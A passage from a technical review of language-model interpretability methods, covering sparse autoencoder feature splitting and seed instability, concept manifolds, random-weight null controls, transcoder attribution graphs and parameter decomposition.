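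The sparsity penalty helps explain why large dictionaries contain such compounds. Suppose a network represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a blue square produces (1, 1). Two separate latents need a strength of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Either option reconstructs the activation perfectly, so training favours the compound if the dictionary has room for it. With three colours and three shapes, a latent for every combination requires nine latents, instead of six for the separate colours and shapes.

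The stitching result is strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The evidence that latents are not atomic is weaker, because the simpler directions explained only 55% of the variance in the original ones. Also, even though the Einstein direction can be divided, GPT-2's later layers might use it as a single unit, and only interventions on those layers could settle that.

### Splitting and absorption

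Larger dictionaries also divide broad latents into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, the base64 latent split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text in a larger dictionary. This would be harmless if the narrow latents together covered the same inputs as the broad one, but sometimes the broad latent remains and fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover.

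Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a mathematics latent that does not activate on algebra because a narrower algebra latent activates instead. This is called feature absorption, and it follows from the same arithmetic as the blue square. If the algebra latent's direction already includes the mathematics component, activating both latents increases the penalty without improving the reconstruction. Someone who looks only at examples where the mathematics latent is active will miss the problem, because the latent is inactive on the algebra examples it should cover.

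To find such gaps, Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent responded. They tested a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that the usual automated score rated easy to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth. Human judges could not distinguish 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent from the original examples, close to the 83% for genuine examples, so poor texts did not cause the failures. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven types of autoencoder they tried. A latent called "harmful requests" could therefore miss many harmful requests, which may be one reason detectors built from a few latents did poorly on unfamiliar data.

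### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Researchers choose a dictionary's size, but its latents also depend on the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the others.

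Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest counterpart under another seed responded to fragments of words. So a latent that is easy to interpret may not appear in a second run.

Leask and colleagues, by contrast, found matches for 94% of latents when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. The type of autoencoder probably accounts for much of the difference. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK, and they found more agreement between runs when they used the older type, which penalises total strength. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often latents reappear across runs, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on one layer of GPT-2. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of other runs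 and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

| Type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of autoencoder reconstructs the activations least accurately. More training did not remove the instability for TopK either, as the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

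Unstable latents matter less than you'd expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them hardly worsened the reconstruction, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

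Different runs may learn different latents that still cover the same region of activation space. Suppose a network places the days of the week around a circle in a plane. One run could cover the circle with four latents and another with the same four rotated by 30° within the plane, and both would reconstruct the days about equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

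In GPT-2, the directions of the unstable latents from one run also approximated those from another well. This is encouraging, but some overlap is unsurprising because the region they cover has about 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole space. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation may not apply to every unstable latent.

Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem as one of identifiability. Mathematicians have proved that no method can recover hidden variables from observations without further assumptions. Low reconstruction error and sparsity show that an autoencoder has found an economical description, but not that it is the only one. A newer method, the sparse shift autoencoder, adds information by training on pairs of texts that differ in certain concepts. It provably recovers those concepts, up to their order and scale, but only if they vary separately.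 If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't distinguish them.

### Curves as units

If several latents are pieces of one circle or curve, the whole shape, called a manifold, may be a better unit of analysis. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B for days, years, temperatures, ages and colours. Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would span the space that contains each curve, but five types of autoencoder spread each curve over many partly redundant latents. For years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they activated every ten years, and others responded to the decade.

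The curves affect the model's output. When Bhalla and colleagues moved the activations step by step from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. Strengthening one latent pushes the activations off the curve, which could explain why steering with a single latent is often unreliable.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a network computing with curves. It describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

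When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisted curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. The model therefore does not seem to store the count along a single direction, even though a linear probe could read it almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$). Ten latents covered the curve. Each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and for most counts two were active.

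A simplified version on a circle shows why a curve is useful. An attention head compares two lists of numbers by multiplying and adding them. If it stored the count $i$ and the line width $k$ as single numbers, the result would be $i \times k$, which just grows with both. If it stores them as angles $\theta i$ and $\theta k$ on a circle, it can rotate one of them by a fixed amount before comparing, and the result is

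$$\cos\bigl(\theta(k - i - \varepsilon)\bigr).$$

As long as the numbers do not wrap around the circle, this is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. Claude's attention heads do something similar with the twisted curve. Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output gives a precise estimate of the space left. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

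Interventions supported this account. Deleting the six-dimensional space substantially harmed the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. On a line of 42 characters, replacing the part of the activations that represents the count with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line.

These experiments don't rule out the ten latents as units, because the latents together reconstruct the curve closely. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as equivalent, but the curve is simpler. One rotation replaces the long list of interactions between latents that they call a "complexity tax". However, they found the curve through the latents. They had first tried patching and probes without latents and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Describing a curve also takes researchers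 a lot of time, and is much easier for a known quantity such as a count than for something like politeness.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several public models, usually in later layers than in Claude and mostly within three dimensions. GPT-2 XL predicted only 20% of line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%, so the skill depends on more than size. T-Tech did not intervene on the curves, but *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* intervened throughout the training of a small model. Deleting the space that represents the count had no effect early in training, but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

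### Roles and fillers

Neither latents nor curves explain how a network keeps track of which word does what. If the activations for a sentence were just the sum of a direction for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would produce the same activations. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks combine each word, or filler, with its role in the sentence. Their formula for the activations is

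$$W\Bigl(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Bigr) + b,$$

where $f_i$ is the list of numbers for a filler and $r_i$ the list for its role. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second, which produces a table. $W$ and $b$ turn the sum of these tables into a list of activations.

For example, let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences give

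$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns stand for subject and object, and the rows for cats and dogs. Simply adding the words would give (1, 1) both times.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to a network's activations, then replaced the activations with the formula's output and checked whether the network still gave the right answer. They started with small networks that reverse lists of letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, each of ten networks got at least 99.98% of answers right. When every letter had the same role, most answers were wrong. A scheme based on neighbouring letters did worse than one based on positions, even though it had 729 possible roles and the position scheme had 21, so the number of adjustable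 values alone does not explain the success.

They then applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. When they replaced the activations for the variable parts of the input in every layer, the model's behaviour stayed largely the same. They could also edit the model's internal representation of a sentence. After they changed the role of "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model responded as if the lawyer were the clever one.

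Ordinary latents could account for these pairs if the model had a separate latent for each one, such as "cats as subject", but this is unlikely. It would require an enormous number of latents, and it doesn't fit the result of another of the experiments. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the formula still worked for sentences in which it was. If the model stored each pair separately, there would be no reason to expect the formula to work for a pair it had not been fitted to.

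There is therefore good evidence that networks combine words with roles systematically, but it does not show which set of roles they use. A richer set can reproduce the results of a simpler one, and McCoy and colleagues did not look for the simplest set that works. They also had to propose the roles themselves, which is feasible for a list or a short sentence but much harder for a long conversation. Roles are compatible with curves, because whatever fills a role could itself be a point on a curve.

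### Maps at several scales

A dictionary can be useful without being unique. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. *Do sparse autoencoders find true features*, an online discussion, includes the argument that splitting features too finely is better than splitting them too coarsely, because researchers can still trace a computation through split features.

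This is a reasonable defence of using autoencoders, but it means they can't be used to prove that a model lacks some feature, because that would require a complete list. The comparison with maps is also too generous, because someone could redraw the atlas from the street plan, but a larger dictionary may have a mathematics latent that omits algebra. A dictionary also doesn't have a single scale. A comment on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* points out that the same dictionary can split some features too finely and miss others because they are too rare.

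Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to include several scales in one dictionary. The first few latents must reconstruct the activations by themselves, as must a larger group that contains them, and so on. This encourages the general latents to stay general. According to *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the method reduces absorption but makes reconstruction slightly worse. It may also make the dictionary less reproducible. In one set of tests on Pythia-160M in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), Matryoshka dictionaries had a consistency score of 0.71 across seeds, compared with 0.84 for TopK and 0.90 for the older type with a penalty.

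Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tried to work out the right size for a dictionary. They want each latent to stand for exactly one concept, each concept to have exactly one latent, and only a few latents to be active at a time. A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts has to omit or combine some concepts, and one with more has to have unused or duplicate latents. The right size is therefore the number of concepts, but nobody has a list of the concepts in a language model, and its length would depend on how finely one divides them. A researcher has to choose a level of detail before using these criteria to judge whether a dictionary suits it.

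Zhang and Wang also found that the usual way of grading dictionaries is misleading, because most scores count every latent equally while a few latents account for a disproportionate share of the activity. Across hundreds of autoencoders with thousands of latents each, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total strength on an input, and in some cases over 30%. The latents with the largest shares were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate each other. A dictionary can therefore get a good average score even when the latents that matter most to an explanation are among its worst. Making dictionaries sparser may not help, since in GPT-2 Small sparser ones usually concentrated more of the activity in a few latents.

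The best dictionary size also depends on the practical task. Leask and colleagues used single latents from their GPT-2 dictionaries to classify texts in eight datasets, for example by language or by the sentiment of a review. The effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied by dataset. When they tried to remove one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not every increase in size hurt performance. Detecting and removing a concept may therefore require different dictionaries for the same layer.

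## Networks with random weights: what a measurement reports when nothing was learned

A sparse autoencoder can divide any activations into latents, and a language model can write a plausible description of many of them. To find out how much these results depend on what the network has learned, researchers run the same method on a network that has learned nothing. This is called a null control, and the best-known one in brain research used a dead fish.

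### The salmon in the scanner

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and measures a signal related to blood flow in each. The researchers tested whether each voxel's signal changed while a photograph was showing. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed a common threshold, p < 0.001, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

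At this threshold, a voxel that does not respond to the photographs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, so about eight of the 8,064 voxels should pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels also have similar signals, so false positives tend to occur in clusters that look like active brain regions. Statisticians call this mistake of applying a threshold meant for one test to thousands of tests the multiple-comparisons problem. The simplest correction divides the acceptable chance of getting any false positives by the number of tests. To keep that chance below 5%, each voxel would have to pass a threshold of about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections, and no voxels passed.

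Standard software already included such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In a full paper with the same title, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 brain-imaging studies published in NeuroImage in 2008 made a correction, compared with only 9 of 42 studies at a conference poster session.

### Saliency maps and probes

The equivalent test for a neural network is to replace its weights with random numbers and run the method again. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, testing maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's answer. They randomised an image classifier in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. The simplest maps, which show how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each pixel, changed along with the weights. Maps from a method called guided backpropagation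 stayed the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that does not use the network.

Other methods multiply each pixel's value by its effect on the answer. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their results are zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit remains visible. For a photograph of a bird, people could still make out the bird in the map after much of the network was randomized, although the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people cannot tell just by looking at a map whether it depends on the network.

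*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the control into a statistical test that works for any method with a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher makes $B$ copies of the network with random weights, applies the method to each from start to finish, and counts the number $K$ of copies that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+K}{B+1}.$$

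If 3 out of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The paper applied this test to probes on BERT. A probe for whether a film review is positive or negative did much better than guessing in every layer, but it was not significantly better than probes on 100 random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

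A sentiment probe does well on a BERT with random weights because the network gives each word its own random list of numbers. "Wonderful" and "awful" get different lists, and a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which list goes with which label. The random layers add to these lists without erasing them. The probe therefore learns about sentiment from the labels, and the network only has to keep words distinguishable.

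A third experiment randomised the layers of Pythia-160M but kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents tokens. Probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Estimates from the embeddings alone were already fairly good ($R^2$ of about 0.45). Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered $R^2$ to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore add something, but most of the information was already in the embeddings.

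### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of the same models. As a stricter control, they also used a trained model that received new random numbers for every token, so a repeated word got different input each time.

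A language model graded each latent by writing a description of it from examples, then using the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts had really activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the stricter control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest model. The scores also varied little with the autoencoder's quality. On Pythia-1B, a deliberately tiny dictionary reconstructed the activations much worse but got similar scores.

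Latents from random models mostly responded to a single word or fragment, such as "trainers", "small" or "Stark", which made them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits for a latent that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. The average entropy rose in later layers of trained models, but in random models it was lower and did not rise. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well, a difference that the average interpretability score does not show.

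A little algebra shows why an autoencoder finds anything in a random network. Suppose the inputs are sparse combinations of features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $z$ contains their strengths, mostly zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z .$$

The features now have different directions but the same strengths, so an autoencoder can still find them. Random networks may also create sparse structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed pure noise through a small random network, the output was easier to reconstruct from a few latents than the noise had been. They do not know which effect matters more in transformers.

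### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data in which they knew every feature. The data had 3,200 features, each with a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and about 20 were present at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct settings, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at once.

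In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK (which picks the strongest latents across a batch of tokens) recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none, while still explaining about 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK does better because it allows exactly 20 active latents for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

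Nobody knows the true features of a real language model. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines that had random parts:

- *Frozen decoder.* Each latent has a fixed random direction. The encoder still learns when to activate it.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* Each latent's direction starts out random and can change during training, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. This allows it to turn by up to 37°.
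- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder's weights are random and fixed, which largely determines what each latent responds to. The decoder and the activation thresholds still learn.

The table shows results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent. In the editing test, researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After the edit, the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the one fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

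| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline does as well on both. Picking the best of several baselines for each measure also favours the baselines slightly, just as testing thousands of voxels made false positives likely in the salmon study. Across two types of autoencoder and three layers, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for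 probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training usually helps, but often surprisingly little on probing and editing.

The editing results for the other two layers are hard to interpret. All the scores were between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to change the target fact but leaves the others alone. One of these autoencoders explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. A tie between trained and frozen autoencoders in those layers may only mean that neither can edit facts.

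Frozen versions of TopK also came close to the trained version on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage on artificial data does not carry over to real models. That may be true, but their evidence is the same scores that barely distinguish trained autoencoders from partly random ones, and such scores might not show TopK's advantage even if it existed.

### Four kinds of failure

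*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the random seed, the sample or an uncorrected threshold | The salmon's 16 voxels |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A linear probe that tries to compute XOR from its two inputs |
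| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | The tens of thousands of interpretations of one XOR network |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The number measures something other than what the researcher claims | Taking a successful sentiment probe as proof that BERT learned about sentiment in training |

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and random networks expose many of the mismatches. Neither solves non-identifiability, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes as the deepest problem. In the paper's example, two neurons, $A$ and $B$, both copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. One explanation credits only $A$ and another only $B$. Each reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, so both would easily beat a random control. Intervening on the neuron an explanation leaves out would show that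 it is incomplete.

### What a failed control proves

If a method gives the same result for a trained network and a random one, the result is not evidence that the trained network learned anything. The result may still be true of the trained network. For example, the deletion experiments suggest that BERT uses parts of speech, even though much of that information comes directly from the words.

A control's outcome can also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the saliency test with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. This time guided backpropagation passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked different for one with random weights. In a photograph with one main object, a good map and an edge detector may highlight mostly the same pixels, so the original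 test could not easily distinguish them.

The soft-frozen decoder is a weak control because it can still learn a lot. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 random directions starting within a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature is less than $10^{-315}$. But a latent does not have to match a feature that closely to be useful. If $r$ is its starting direction and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it, training can move the latent to

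$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,f .$$

This direction has a similarity of 0.8 to the starting direction, as required, and 0.6 to the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong match.

Both decoder baselines have a fully trainable encoder, which determines when each latent activates. The interpretability score depends only on when latents activate, so a high score for these baselines does not show that random latents are interpretable. The frozen encoder is a better test. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But its input is still the activations of a trained Gemma, so some of the latents' interpretability may come from what Gemma learned.

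The main negative conclusions hold despite these objections. A high average interpretability score does not show that an autoencoder has found features that the network learned, and the experiments on artificial data show directly that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the true features. These results do not imply that the latents of trained models are meaningless, and neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues claim that they do.

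Positive results still hold where the trained network clearly beats a suitable control, as with parts of speech in BERT's middle layers. The evidence for the curve that Claude uses to place line breaks also largely holds, because it includes interventions that changed a specific behaviour, which a random network doesn't have. Interventions are not always enough, though, since the flexible mappings that Sutter and colleagues trained could match an algorithm even to random networks.

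A practical detector of harmful requests does not need to pass this kind of control. The more relevant comparison is with a simpler detector, such as one that only counts words.

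## Measuring the computation: transcoder graphs and weight decomposition

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in January 2025 that even in a trained network, latents may reflect the data more than the model. Dividing up a layer's activations, they argued, is likely to find features of the activations, which help describe how the activations are distributed, but may miss the features of the model, which its later layers use.

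They imagine a model with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, that always lie on some complicated curve in the data. For a simpler curve, suppose that $y$ is always $x^2$, so the model only receives pairs like (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). If the model has learned to add the two numbers, it does not use the relationship between them. Given (2, 7), which is not on the curve, it would still return 9. But anyone who studies its activations will find the curve and may think it important.

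Activations can also fail to show something the model uses. Suppose one combination of ten neurons' activations approximates $x^2$, and the next layer uses only that combination. The activations alone don't identify that combination, because it depends on the next layer's weights.

Researchers can tell the two kinds of feature apart by intervening on them, as they did with the curve that Claude uses to place line breaks. But they can't do this by hand for millions of latents, so some have looked for methods that take the computation into account from the start.

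### A replacement for the MLPs

A transcoder is designed much like a sparse autoencoder, but it reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its latents imitate a step of the computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders on an 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their version, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP there and of every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

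$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k},$$

where $a^k$ contains the strengths of the latents that read at layer $k$. Training makes these predictions accurate while keeping most strengths at zero.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. With 10 million latents, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong and easy ones, where it was more than 80% confident.

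Because half of the answers differ, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected replacement for each prompt they study. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token, and they fix the attention weights at the values the original model computed. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and the corrections, which they call error nodes. An arrow from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the value

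$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

so a latent with strength 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1. The arrows into a latent add up to its total input. Error nodes have no arrows leading into them, since nobody knows what produced them.

A short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output, counting indirect routes.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

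In the graph for "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the size of the answer and its last digit separately.

1. Latents on the two numbers respond to their last digits, 6 and 9, and to their approximate sizes.
2. One group of latents responds to the combination of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. It promotes answers that end in 5.
3. Other groups combine the approximate sizes and promote answers near 92.
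4. Together these favour 95.

The combination latents in step 2 are necessary because a latent can only add up its inputs and apply a threshold. Suppose one latent responded to every pair that makes 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its combined input for those two pairs is the same as for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because they contain the same four numbers. If both correct pairs exceed the threshold, at least one of the wrong pairs must exceed it too.

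Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of latents in the original model. Reversing the group for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact. The model then output 98 with high confidence, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, reversing the group for the 9 should have given 92, but the model output 91. The two routes are well supported, but the graph did not predict the exact answers.

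The researchers could also check their labels for addition, because they could see how each latent responds to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had made many mistakes when labeling latents from examples in ordinary text. For instance, they had labeled a latent "the sum ends in 5" when it was for "6 plus 9". They expect labels to be worse for subjects like refusal, where no such check exists.

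### How much a graph captures

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt. Completeness, which gives partial credit, is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on important nodes. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues picked as representative, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, which each cover a single layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37.

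Pruning lowers the scores further. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, one with 55 had 0.70, and one with 27 had 0.58. All these figures describe influence within the corrected replacement, so they are shares of the original model's computation only if the two work the same way.

The evidence is mixed on whether transcoder graphs match the original model's computation. A latent's influence on another in the graph predicted fairly well the effect of removing it from the original model (rank correlation 0.72). When researchers made the same change in the original model and in the replacement model built from transcoders, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. A latent that writes to many layers can also hide steps in the computation. On a prompt about capitals,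 single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders reduced the chain to latents in the first layer, which is easier to read but may not match the steps the model takes.

Attention is the most serious gap, because the graphs take the attention weights as given. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traces this choice to a latent that marks the text after "(b)" as the correct answer, but doesn't show how the model identified it as correct. Error nodes can explain just as little. When Claude refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, error nodes made up almost the entire graph at the scrambled words. The graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when the model gave its answer because one of them was suppressed.

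Despite these limits, the method has spread. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### Dividing the weights

A transcoder is still a separate network trained to imitate the original. Parameter decomposition instead divides the original weights into pieces. Apollo Research introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which mostly recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks but needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed mechanisms together. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), made the approach more practical by using smaller pieces and learning which ones matter for each input. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from the interpretability company Goodfire,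 compares SPD to Jenga, where players remove blocks from a tower without letting it fall.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) applied a third version, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a whole language model.

**Pieces.** Each weight matrix becomes a sum of rank-one matrices plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

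A rank-one matrix measures how far the activations point in the direction $V_c$ and writes that amount in the direction $U_c$. There can be more of these rank-one pieces than the original weight matrix has rows or columns, so superposition is not an obstacle.

A second neural network takes the model's activations as input and gives each piece a **causal importance** $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 means that removing the piece at that token should not affect the output, and a value of 1 means that the piece must be kept.

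**Removal.** Training then multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, so important pieces stay as they are and unimportant ones can take any strength from zero to full. The model's predictions should hardly change. Training can't try every combination, so it uses random ones together with adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to change the predictions as much as possible.

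The pieces should meet four requirements:

- *Parameter-faithful.* They add up to the original weights.
- *Minimal.* As few as possible are important on any one input.
- *Mechanistically faithful.* Any selection that includes all the important pieces gives the same output.
- *Simple.* Each piece involves as little machinery as possible.

### Why every combination matters

Earlier methods often removed all the supposedly unimportant parts at once, which is a weaker test. Suppose that on some input, piece $A$ raises a word's score by 5 and piece $B$ lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both appear unimportant. But removing only $A$ lowers the score by 5, and removing half of $A$ lowers it by 2.5, so VPD has to count both pieces as important.

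The stricter test also rules out pieces that just memorise the data. Take a matrix that receives two numbers and outputs them unchanged, and suppose the data contain only the inputs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). The natural decomposition has one piece for each number and needs 1.67 pieces per input on average, because two of the three inputs use both. A decomposition with three pieces, each of which reads and writes the direction of one input, gives the right output with only one piece per input, so it looks more economical.

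The three-piece version fails when unimportant pieces stay on. For the input (1, 0), the matching piece returns the correct output, (1, 0). But the piece for (−0.5, 0.866) responds with strength −0.5 and adds (0.25, −0.433), so the output becomes (1.25, −0.433). In the natural decomposition, the piece for the second number responds with strength zero to this input, so leaving it on, fully or partly, doesn't change the output. This is why VPD should not suffer from feature splitting.

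The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains one input and a different set explains another, a model with both sets should still handle both inputs.

### A language model in 9,972 pieces

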